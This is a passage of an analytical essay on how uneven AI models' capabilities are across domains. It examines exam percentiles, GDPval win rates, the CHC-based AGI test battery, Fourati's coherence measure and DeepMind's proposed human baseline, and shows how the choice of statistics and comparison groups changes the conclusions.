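In the August 2026 technical report *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues used a model that deals directly with questions that require several abilities at once. They profiled six AI systems on about 19,500 questions, again all scored automatically. They also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires, so that an organisation can compare a system's strengths with the needs of a job.

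Their model subtracts a question's demand from the system's capability on each dimension the question requires. The resulting margin is positive where the system has ability to spare and negative where it falls short. The model then combines the margins into the log odds of a right answer, and the way it combines them greatly affects the result. In the Policy Lab's example, the margins would be 6 − 4 = 2 in formal sciences and 1 − 3 = −2 in natural sciences. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the model can average the margins, which gives log odds of 0 and a 50% chance of success. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the log odds are −2 and the chance is 12%.

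Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can produce either result or anything in between:

log odds = α − (1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

A temperature τ near 0 gives the plain average, and a very large τ gives the weakest link. With τ = 1 and the constant α at 0, the chance in the example is 21%. Because the model uses all the answers together, it can attribute such failures to the weak ability instead of the strong one. It also gives a range of plausible values for each capability, which is wider where there is less evidence.

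Prunty and colleagues reduced 18 capabilities to the eight dimensions. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated the questions, but the two models' ratings were almost unrelated for attention with inhibitory control and for remembering to do things later. Prunty and colleagues dropped both capabilities, so a weakness in either would not appear in the profiles. On the other 16, the two raters' rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and their ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of the questions. Most ratings fall in a narrow band, which makes agreement within one level weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable. Prunty and colleagues then merged capabilities that tended to occur in the same questions.

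| Dimension | Share of questions that require it | Share of those at level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | 100% | 16% |
| Language | 100% | 3% |
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 99% | 16% |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 11% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 7% |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 6% |
| Social cognition | 42% | 8% |
| Object permanence | 36% | 13% |

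No question reaches level 5 on any dimension. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, but averaging across two raters and several capabilities also removes extreme values. The problem is worst for language, where 97% of the questions are at level 1 or 2. With α at 0, two systems with capabilities of 5 and 7 on the model's scale would get 95% and 99% of level-2 questions right if those questions required only language, so a large difference in ability would barely show. Estimates of poorly tested abilities also stay close to 3, the model's starting assumption for every dimension, which tends to make a profile look more even.

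The main finding is that the systems "differed more across cognitive dimensions than across model families". This fits Rasheed and colleagues' vision tests, where systems from different developers had much the same strengths and weaknesses. But Prunty and colleagues do not assume that the same level on two dimensions is equivalent. Each step up their scales multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, and they do not claim that a level corresponds to a fixed share of people. A gap between social cognition and language may therefore come partly from how strictly each rubric defines its levels. Comparing systems on the same dimension avoids this problem, so the evidence that systems have similar strengths and weaknesses is stronger than the evidence for how uneven each system's abilities are.

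The comparison between systems also has a weakness, because raising all eight capabilities by one unit and lowering α by one leaves every predicted answer unchanged. The answers can therefore determine the gaps between a system's capabilities but not their overall level, which depends on the starting assumptions. Those assumptions keep the capabilities fairly close to 3 and let α vary widely, so much of the difference between a strong system and a weak one may show up in α instead of in the capabilities. If so, the estimated capabilities will make the systems look more alike than they are.

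## Evidence from comparisons with human test-takers and professionals

Exams that many people have already taken allow a more direct comparison with humans than Zhou and colleagues' rating scales, whose link to human ability has not been confirmed. If the results are public, anyone can calculate the share of test-takers a model would have outscored, whether the exam is in law or chemistry.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 26 exams

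OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 34 tests. It includes a percentile, the share of test-takers who scored lower, for 26 of them. Many percentiles are ranges because large groups of people get the same mark. The Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, have only five marks, and everyone with the top mark in biology shares the range from the 85th to the 100th percentile.

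The z-scores below are calculated from the middle of each percentile range, assuming that human scores follow a bell curve. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, both models are placed at the 2.5th percentile because OpenAI says only that they scored below the 5th.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 z | GPT-4 z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10 | 90 | −1.28 | 1.28 |
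| LSAT (law school entrance) | 40 | 88 | −0.25 | 1.17 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 87 | 93 | 1.13 | 1.48 |
| SAT Math | 70 | 89 | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25 | 80 | −0.67 | 0.84 |
| GRE Verbal | 63 | 99 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| GRE Writing | 54 | 54 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Biology olympiad semifinal | 31–33 | 99–100 | −0.47 | 2.58 |
| Codeforces | below 5 | below 5 | −1.96 | −1.96 |
| AP Art History | 86–100 | 86–100 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
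| AP Biology | 62–85 | 85–100 | 0.63 | 1.44 |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7 | 43–59 | −1.81 | 0.03 |
| AP Chemistry | 22–46 | 71–88 | −0.41 | 0.82 |
| AP English Language | 14–44 | 14–44 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| AP English Literature | 8–22 | 8–22 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| AP Environmental Science | 91–100 | 91–100 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 33–48 | 84–100 | −0.24 | 1.41 |
| AP Microeconomics | 60–82 | 82–100 | 0.55 | 1.34 |
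| AP Physics 2 | 30–66 | 66–84 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| AP Psychology | 83–100 | 83–100 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| AP Statistics | 40–63 | 85–100 | 0.04 | 1.44 |
| AP US Government | 77–88 | 88–100 | 0.93 | 1.55 |
| AP US History | 74–89 | 89–100 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| AP World History | 65–87 | 65–87 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 10–19 | 6–12 | −1.06 | −1.34 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 4–8 | 45–66 | −1.55 | 0.14 |

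GPT-4 ranked higher than GPT-3.5 on 17 exams, the same on eight and lower on one, the AMC 10. The average percentile rose from 50 to 74. The unchanged results include GRE Writing and both AP English exams, so GPT-4's large gains in science and law did not extend to essays about literature and language.

The spread hardly changed. The standard deviation of the percentiles fell from 30.1 to 28.9, while that of the z-scores rose from 1.00 to 1.07. They moved in opposite directions because the same gain in z-score adds fewer percentile points near the top and bottom of the scale. Moving up by one human standard deviation takes a test-taker from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over its predecessor on the bar exam and about 67 on the biology olympiad, but its z-score gain was larger on the olympiad, at 3.04 against 2.56.

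In the middle of the range, percentiles make modest differences in scores look huge. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models on an exam for trainee plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78%, which put them at the 3rd and 97th percentiles among 1,255 trainees. If the trainees' scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was only about 7 percentage points.

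Neither change in spread is robust. The trend changes direction when the ranges are treated differently.

| Calculation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles, low end of each range | 29.6 | 29.9 | +1% |
| Percentiles, middle of each range | 30.1 | 28.9 | −4% |
| Percentiles, high end of each range | 31.5 | 28.5 | −9% |
| z-scores, middle of each range | 1.00 | 1.07 | +7% |
| z-scores, leaving out Codeforces | 0.94 | 0.93 | −2% |
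| z-scores, top AP marks counted as the 99.9th percentile | 1.35 | 1.56 | +16% |

OpenAI's chart used the low end of each percentile range, to be conservative. That doesn't work for z-scores, because the 0th percentile corresponds to minus infinity. The Codeforces row shows how much a single result can matter. The rating rose from 260 for GPT-3.5 to 392 for GPT-4, but the percentile is too coarse to show the improvement.

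The last row deals with the ceiling on marks. GPT-4 earned the top mark on nine of the 15 AP exams, and GPT-3.5 on three. A top mark shows only that a model did at least as well as the best 9–18% of students, and the model might have done far better. If GPT-4 did, it was more uneven than GPT-3.5, because its strong subjects were further ahead of its weak ones than the marks indicate. OpenAI also had to estimate the two AMC percentiles, because the official ones were not yet available. The exams are therefore good evidence that performance rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but poor evidence of how the spread changed.

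### Which people took the test

GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam was the most widely quoted figure in the table. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that it was too high because OpenAI had compared the model with a weak group of candidates. The examiners publish no official percentiles, and the figure seems to come from unofficial charts for the February exam in Illinois, which is taken mostly by people who failed in July.

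Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the comparison group. He worked out the last two rows from the average score of first-time candidates and the pass rate in New York, assuming that scores followed a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates in July | 62 | 79 | 42 |
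| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The abstract of his paper gives the last overall figure as 48, not 45, but 45 fits his other numbers better. If 298 is the 62nd percentile of a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, the standard deviation is about 34. About 30 in every hundred first-time candidates then score below the usual pass mark of 270, and GPT-4 outscores about 32 of the 70 who pass.

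The right row to use depends on the question. NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez as saying that first-time candidates are the most accurate comparison, unless the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, in which case it is those who passed. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

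The comparison group also affects how uneven the model looks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam and 140 on the essays. The gap between its percentiles on the two halves is 26 points when it is compared with February candidates and 54 when it is compared with those who passed. The essay score is uncertain, since Martínez replicated the 158 but found that the essay grading had departed from the official procedure.

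Changing the comparison group for one exam removes most of the increase in spread across all 26. Compared with first-time candidates on that exam, GPT-3.5 drops from the 10th percentile to the 2nd and GPT-4 from the 90th to the 62nd. The spread in z-scores across all the exams is then 1.05 for GPT-3.5 and 1.07 for GPT-4.

The other exams have the same problem, because different people take each one. GPT-4 scored at the 89th percentile on SAT Math, which applicants to American colleges take, and between the 6th and 12th on the AMC 10, which attracts students who like mathematics enough to enter a contest. The gap within this one subject is 2.57 human standard deviations. Some of it comes from harder questions and some from stronger competition, but the two effects can't be separated using the table.

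### What a sound human baseline needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, lists what developers should disclose about human baselines. They should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, such as which resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they differed noticeably from it.

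A human baseline can be weak even when its limitations are disclosed. The number of people matters for measuring spread because a small group gives a poor estimate of the human standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical error in an estimate from n people is about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of the true value. This is 35% with five people, 10% with 50 and 2% with the 1,255 trainee surgeons. With five people, a model whose true z-score is 2 could easily seem to have one of 1.5 or 3.1, even if the human average were exactly right. If each domain has its own small group, these errors differ between domains and add spread unrelated to the model's abilities.

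What an average human score means depends on how people were recruited, as the bar exam shows, and on their incentives. A candidate whose career depends on the result tries harder than an online worker paid a flat fee. A quarter of participants dropped out of LeGris and colleagues' puzzle study, which suggests that motivation was a problem there. If people try hard in one domain and not in another, the model will look better in the second.

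People and models should also have equal time and tools, or the differences should at least be known. The bar exam is closed-book for people, but Martínez points out that GPT-4 absorbed so much text in training that it effectively takes it open-book. This advantage is much larger in domains that reward recall than in those that reward drawing or planning, so a model looks more uneven than it would if people could look things up.

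A baseline for measuring jaggedness needs the whole distribution of human scores, because a mean alone doesn't show how many people a model outscored. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, however, accepts a mean as the summary without further justification.

### An average person is smoother than a real one

Even a perfect human baseline can make a model look strangely uneven, because averaging over many people cancels out the unevenness of each one. A real person might have a z-score of 1.2 in vocabulary and −0.5 in mental rotation, but the average person scores exactly 0 in every domain. The jaggedness index J of Morris and colleagues is therefore 0 for this imaginary person by definition.

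How uneven a typical real person is depends on how closely human abilities go together. Suppose each person's z-score in a domain is

z = √r × g + √(1 − r) × e

where g is the person's general ability, the same in every domain, and e is a separate strength or weakness in that domain. If g and e are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between any two domains is r. General ability raises or lowers the whole profile, so only the second term creates spread within a person. Across many domains that spread is √(1 − r), or 0.87 if r is 0.25, 0.71 if r is 0.5 and 0.5 if r is 0.75.

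GPT-4's spread of 1.07 across the exams should therefore be compared with a typical person's spread, not with 0. GPT-4 would be about 1.5 times as uneven as a typical person if r were 0.5, and about 1.2 times as uneven if r were 0.25. Calculating r for these 26 exams would require scores from people who took all of them.

Calling a model jagged can mean that its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people in general, or that its abilities are more uneven than an individual person's. Comparing the model with human averages can support the first claim, but the second requires scores from the same individuals in every domain. Someone deciding whether to give a model one employee's varied work needs the second comparison, because the employee also has weak spots.

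### Professionals in 44 occupations

The contrast is greatest when a different human specialist does each task, as in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals for *GDPval* from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work and complete them. One task asks investment bankers for an overview of competitors in last-mile delivery, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human's work with the model's without being told which was which. Because lawyers did the legal tasks and nurses did the nursing ones, no single person could match the human side of this test.

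The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the graders preferred the model's work. It was 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. A win rate resembles a percentile, since it estimates the share of the recruited specialists the model would beat. It isn't a z-score, because each task has only one human answer, which doesn't show how much professionals differ.

Patwardhan and colleagues chart the results by occupation but describe them only briefly. In some occupations every model had a low win rate, while in others several models came close to parity. The strongest models did best in the government, retail trade and wholesale trade sectors. As in Rasheed and colleagues' vision tests, models from different developers seem to share many weaknesses.

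The occupational results are too noisy to measure one model's spread. The graded set has five tasks per occupation. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 45 comparisons per occupation. If a model had the same 39% chance of winning in every occupation and the comparisons were independent, its win rates across the 44 occupations would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best and worst would typically be more than 30 points apart. If the nine comparisons on each task always agreed, the standard deviation would be 22 points.

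A low score for an occupation may reflect long tasks or a particular file type more than the field of knowledge. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell as tasks got longer. They also varied by file type. The Decoder (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text work and 48% on slide presentations, while GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so these figures do not establish that the models write badly and format well.

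Later models have scored much higher overall. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9% in April 2026. These scores may not be comparable with the earlier four, which leave out ties. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports a win rate and a separate rate that includes ties. Both newer figures are averages over all the occupations, so they don't show whether the gap has closed for the occupations where models did worst.

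Floor and ceiling effects alone are likely to make the spread across occupations rise and then fall as models improve. At an average win rate of m, the standard deviation across occupations can be at most √(m(1 − m)), which is 33 points for GPT-4o, 49 for GPT-5 and 36 for GPT-5.5. If win rates by occupation can be obtained for successive models, it would therefore be better to convert them to logits or z-scores before comparing their spread.

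GDPval also excludes some kinds of work on which models may be weak, including physical work, tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, and tasks that require talking to other people. Its instructions are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Including the excluded work and less complete instructions would probably lower the weakest scores in a model's profile.

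*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44. The set has at most 2.3 tasks per new occupation on average, too few to profile a model's abilities. The paper's results use only the original GDPval tasks.

### One user's observations of the newest models

Win and loss counts reveal little about how a model falls short. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often judged it acceptable but not as good. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of ratings they preferred it to the human's work.

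Ethan Mollick's essays on successive models describe such shortfalls in more detail. In April 2025, he called o3 and Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning they were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to tell where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had improved on every task he tried. By November, in One Useful Thing, he considered Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer.

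In the November essay, Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard into a game console without public instructions and planned a business after reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. Its weaknesses often appeared in the same projects as its strengths. Asked to recreate a famously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, it produced an accurate but joyless website. After Mollick complained, it made a children's game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the poems' rhythm and word choice without considering what Auden had written about them. It noticed none of these problems itself, but fixed each one within minutes of being told.

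If that is typical, dividing tests by subject will miss much of the remaining unevenness. Scores for coding, business and literature would all be high, and the model's weakness in judging its own work would lower each one slightly instead of showing up as a separate low score. Mollick is unsure whether the cause is the model, a difference in taste or his own instructions.

Mollick had early access to the models, and he chose the tasks and mostly judged the results himself. He compared the business plan with those of his MBA students, the research paper with the work of second-year doctoral students, and a video with what a human expert could make with code alone. The model did well against each baseline, but the baselines differ too much to show whether it is better at business than at research.

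## Evidence from human cognitive test batteries

Psychologists often give one person a battery of tests, each measuring a different mental ability, and use the results to profile that person's strengths and weaknesses. Such a battery has existed for AI models since October 2025. Its list of abilities comes from a theory of human intelligence rather than from whichever exams are available.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that sorts tests into groups by how strongly people's scores on them correlate. Each group counts as an ability. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, while the link between vocabulary and mental rotation is weaker. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the theory's three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid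 reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this theory into a test for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. One of its 33 authors is Kevin McGrew, who combined the earlier models into the present theory. The test leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, from a list of 16 broad ones. It also merges general and specialised knowledge and splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which gives ten domains.

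### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows the percentage of each domain's points that each model earned, so a model's average across the domains equals its total score.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 60 | 100 |
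| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information, for example from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing any | 40 | 40 |
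| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 30 | 30 |
| Average | | 27 | 57 |
| Standard deviation | | 26.9 | 31.3 |
| Coefficient of variation | | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities, and a model often earns either all of an ability's points or none. Common sense, for example, is worth two points, which a model earns only if it scores above 85% on a test about everyday physics and above 80% on one about everyday morality. In science, the top mark on an AP exam in physics, chemistry or biology earns one point (physics requires two exams), and proficiency in any two of these subjects earns the maximum of two points.

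Hendrycks and colleagues define other tasks with only a description and some examples, because they wanted a definition that would outlast any particular dataset. They say anyone can grade a model using the best tests available at the time, and that different people may arrive at different totals. The scores in the table are Hendrycks and colleagues' own estimates.

Even the science points are open to disagreement. GPT-4 has two here, but OpenAI's exam results alone would earn it only one, because it got the top mark in biology but not in chemistry or Physics 2. The second point may still be justified, since a top mark is enough to show proficiency but other evidence is also acceptable. Awarding one point instead would reduce GPT-4's standard deviation from 26.9 to 25.0, a change about two fifths as large as the difference between the two models.

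Hendrycks and colleagues cap scores at the level of a well-educated adult because they want to know whether a model has the abilities such a person commonly has, not the combined expertise of all such people. GPT-5 therefore cannot score above 100 in mathematics, however much better it is than most adults. The battery measures how far a model falls below the adult standard but not how far it exceeds it, and jaggedness usually means both.

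### Why the spread both rose and fell

The standard deviation rose by 17% between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the coefficient of variation fell by 45%. GPT-5's abilities are further apart in points, but the differences are smaller relative to its overall level. GPT-4's standard deviation was about as large as its average score, while GPT-5's is little more than half its average score.

The average gain was 30 points per domain. If every domain had gained 30, the standard deviation would have stayed at 26.9 and the coefficient of variation would have fallen to 0.47, which is lower than its actual value. The coefficient therefore fell only because the average rose, and the uneven gains made the fall smaller. Reasoning gained 70 points and mathematics and hearing gained 60 each, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory gained nothing.

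As in the Gemini example, the result changes when the coefficient of variation is calculated from shortfalls. GPT-4 fell short by an average of 73 points per domain and GPT-5 by 43, so the coefficient of variation of the shortfalls rose from 0.37 to 0.73. GPT-5's failures are therefore more concentrated in particular domains than GPT-4's.

The limits of the scale also affect the standard deviation. GPT-4's four zeros may hide large differences in ability, because a model that narrowly misses every pass mark still scores zero. GPT-5's average of 57 leaves slightly more room for spread than GPT-4's average of 27. The standard deviation rose from 60% of the largest value possible at GPT-4's average to 63% of the largest possible at GPT-5's, a small increase that a few different grading decisions could reverse.

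Later models will run into the opposite limit, because no model with a total of 89% or more can have a standard deviation as large as GPT-5's. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a model that scores 90% overall but zero in memory storage, which they compare to a person with amnesia. It would have perfect scores in the other nine domains and a standard deviation of exactly 30, so by this measure it would count as more even than GPT-5.

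There seem to be no published scores on this battery for 2026 models. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses their table for its "frontier model". The battery therefore allows only one comparison between two generations, which is not enough to establish a trend.

### A score that penalises weak domains

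Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the total score itself. An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for a missing memory, whereas many tasks need both. Fourati therefore replaces it with power means, a family of averages that can give extra weight to low scores. For n scores s and an exponent p, the power mean is

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

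With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. A model that scores 90 and 10 in two domains gets 50, 30 and 18 on these three means, while a model that scores 50 in both gets 50 on all three.

No single exponent is obviously right, so Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, although the domain scores in the paper's appendix add up to 57%. With the scores in the table above, the result is 23%.)

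GPT-5's zero on memory storage has a large effect on this figure. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other nine scores are, and zero cannot be raised to a negative power, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of a perfect score. The geometric mean of ten domains uses the tenth root of that value, which is about 0.25. The other nine domains contribute a factor of 0.61, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 15%. If the replacement value were one hundredth of a perfect score, its tenth root would be 0.63 and the geometric mean would be 39%.

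The next table shows what happens to GPT-5's results when only its memory storage score changes.

| Memory storage score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over all exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.0001 (Fourati's floor) | 57 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| 1 | 57 | 39 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 | 37 | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 | 54 |

Increasing GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 1 out of 100 raises its final score from 23% to 36%. Fourati also simulates an increase from 0 to 30, which raises the final score to 54%. Adding the same 30 points to visual processing would raise it only to about 25%. Whether GPT-5 scores 23% or 36% thus depends on the difference between no memory and almost none, which a battery with pass marks cannot measure.

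Averaging over many exponents makes the result less sensitive to the floor than the geometric mean is, at least while the floor is tiny. Removing the floor lowers the final score only from 23% to 22%. But because the grading is so coarse, a floor of 1 would be just as easy to defend, and it would raise GPT-5's score by more than half.

Fourati argues that the stricter score is more realistic because it is closer to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because a model's percentage on a test depends on how hard the questions are, and an easier test would have matched the ordinary average just as well.

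The score also combines level and spread. A model that scored 24 in every domain would be perfectly even and would still match GPT-5's 24%. The rise from 7% to 24% could therefore reflect higher abilities, more even ones or both. Dividing each score by the ordinary average gives 0.26 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5 is more balanced relative to its level. Most of that improvement comes from GPT-5 scoring zero in one domain, compared with four for GPT-4.

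Fourati's measure, unlike the standard deviation, indicates how well a model would do at work that needs every ability at once. The hypothetical model with nine perfect scores and no memory has a smaller standard deviation than GPT-5, but it scores only about 38% on Fourati's measure. A user who needs an assistant to remember last week's decisions would find that score more informative. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can hide such a weakness and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

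### Whether human categories suit machines

All these calculations assume that the ten domains are meaningful units for a machine. The evidence for the domains comes from people, and test scores that correlate in people need not correlate in models. Two sets of scores from the battery suggest that they sometimes don't. GPT-4 earned full marks for writing but none for recognising letters, a category that includes counting the r's in "raspberry". GPT-5 scored 60% in auditory processing. It earned full marks for transcribing speech and two thirds of the marks for its voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart, whereas a person who can transcribe a lecture can usually hear whether two nonsense words rhyme.

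In such cases, the domain average does not describe a single ability and hides some of the unevenness. Fourati shows this by applying the geometric mean within domains as well, which lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%. The score falls mainly because the model failed to infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback, a task worth one of the ten reasoning points. The tiny floor value also affects this result, so the size of the drop means little, but the variation within the domain is real.

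Memory is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 no points for storage because it doesn't retain what it learns between conversations. Users get around this by putting long documents into the conversation, and developers let models search databases. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a weakness. One could equally say that a system that writes notes and reads them the next day has a nonhuman kind of memory. On that view, the zero that dominates Fourati's score may be right for the model alone but not for the product people use.

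Speed raises a similar problem. GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer when it reasons at length, so the setting that helps it with hard problems lowers its speed score. Speed is a fairly stable trait in people, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's speed also depends on the hardware and the network connection. The paper recommends measuring speed but leaves it off its own list of abilities, whereas speed makes up a tenth of the total in the earlier battery.

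The decision to leave out physical abilities is just as open to dispute, because researchers who use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory still have to decide which of its abilities a machine needs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from that theory, but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability on the grounds that human cognition depends on having a body. A text-only system with perfect scores in everything else could score at most 50% on that scale.

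François Chollet views intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new tasks. This leads to a more basic objection, that a battery that mostly tests what a model can already do measures the wrong thing. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's approach with the human test battery and with performance-based definitions, and concludes that the three measure separate quantities. If so, better data will not settle which profile is correct.

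The best argument for human categories is that they fit the question Hendrycks and colleagues ask, which is whether a machine can do everything a person can do. Answering it requires a list of what people can do, however the machine's own abilities are organised. The categories are much less suited to explaining why a model fails or predicting what it will fail at next. A grouping based on how models' own scores vary would probably work better for those purposes.

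### Google DeepMind's proposal for a human baseline

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that would fix several of these problems. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Problem solving and social cognition draw on several of the other faculties.

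They judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. For memory, this means asking how much information the system retains, how accurately and for how long, without assuming separate short-term and long-term stores. They add text perception, which has no direct human equivalent, because models take in text as chunks of characters instead of seeing it on a page. They suggest, as a minimum standard, that a model should understand a text as well as a person who reads it.

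The procedure has three stages.

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and undergo checks by an independent party.

2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They should have the same instructions, response format and tools as the system.

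3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

This would give every faculty the same reference population, which the exams GPT-4 took did not have. It would also remove the ceiling at a well-educated adult's level, since a system could score anywhere in the human range. Percentiles would still not show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample.

Giving people and AI systems the same tools in a test is difficult. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate whole systems, including their built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. But if a system looks up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They suggest deciding task by task which tools to allow.

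They say that a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the people in the sample. That understates how unusual its profile would be. If scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5 among people, only one person in 11 is above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. As with the exams, comparing a system's spread with a real person's would require each participant to complete all the tasks.

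The framework has no results so far. Burnell and colleagues profile only three hypothetical systems, and consider existing tests inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design tests for five of the ten faculties.

The same model would also have a different profile under the DeepMind framework. GPT-5 scored 90 to 100 in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are three of the ten domains in the 2025 battery. In the DeepMind framework, knowledge is one part of memory and reading is one part of perception, while attention and metacognition are each a full faculty.

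## How the choice of domains changes the result

GPT-5's abilities are further apart than GPT-4's across the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, but much closer together across four of those domains. A researcher can change the spread without changing any scores by leaving a domain out, splitting it in two or counting it more than once.

### Two groups of domains in GPT-4 and GPT-5

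Four of the ten domains are close to what schools teach and test: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. The other six are working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four school-like domains | 45 | 90 |
| Standard deviation among the four | 29.6 | 12.2 |
| Average of the other six | 15 | 35 |
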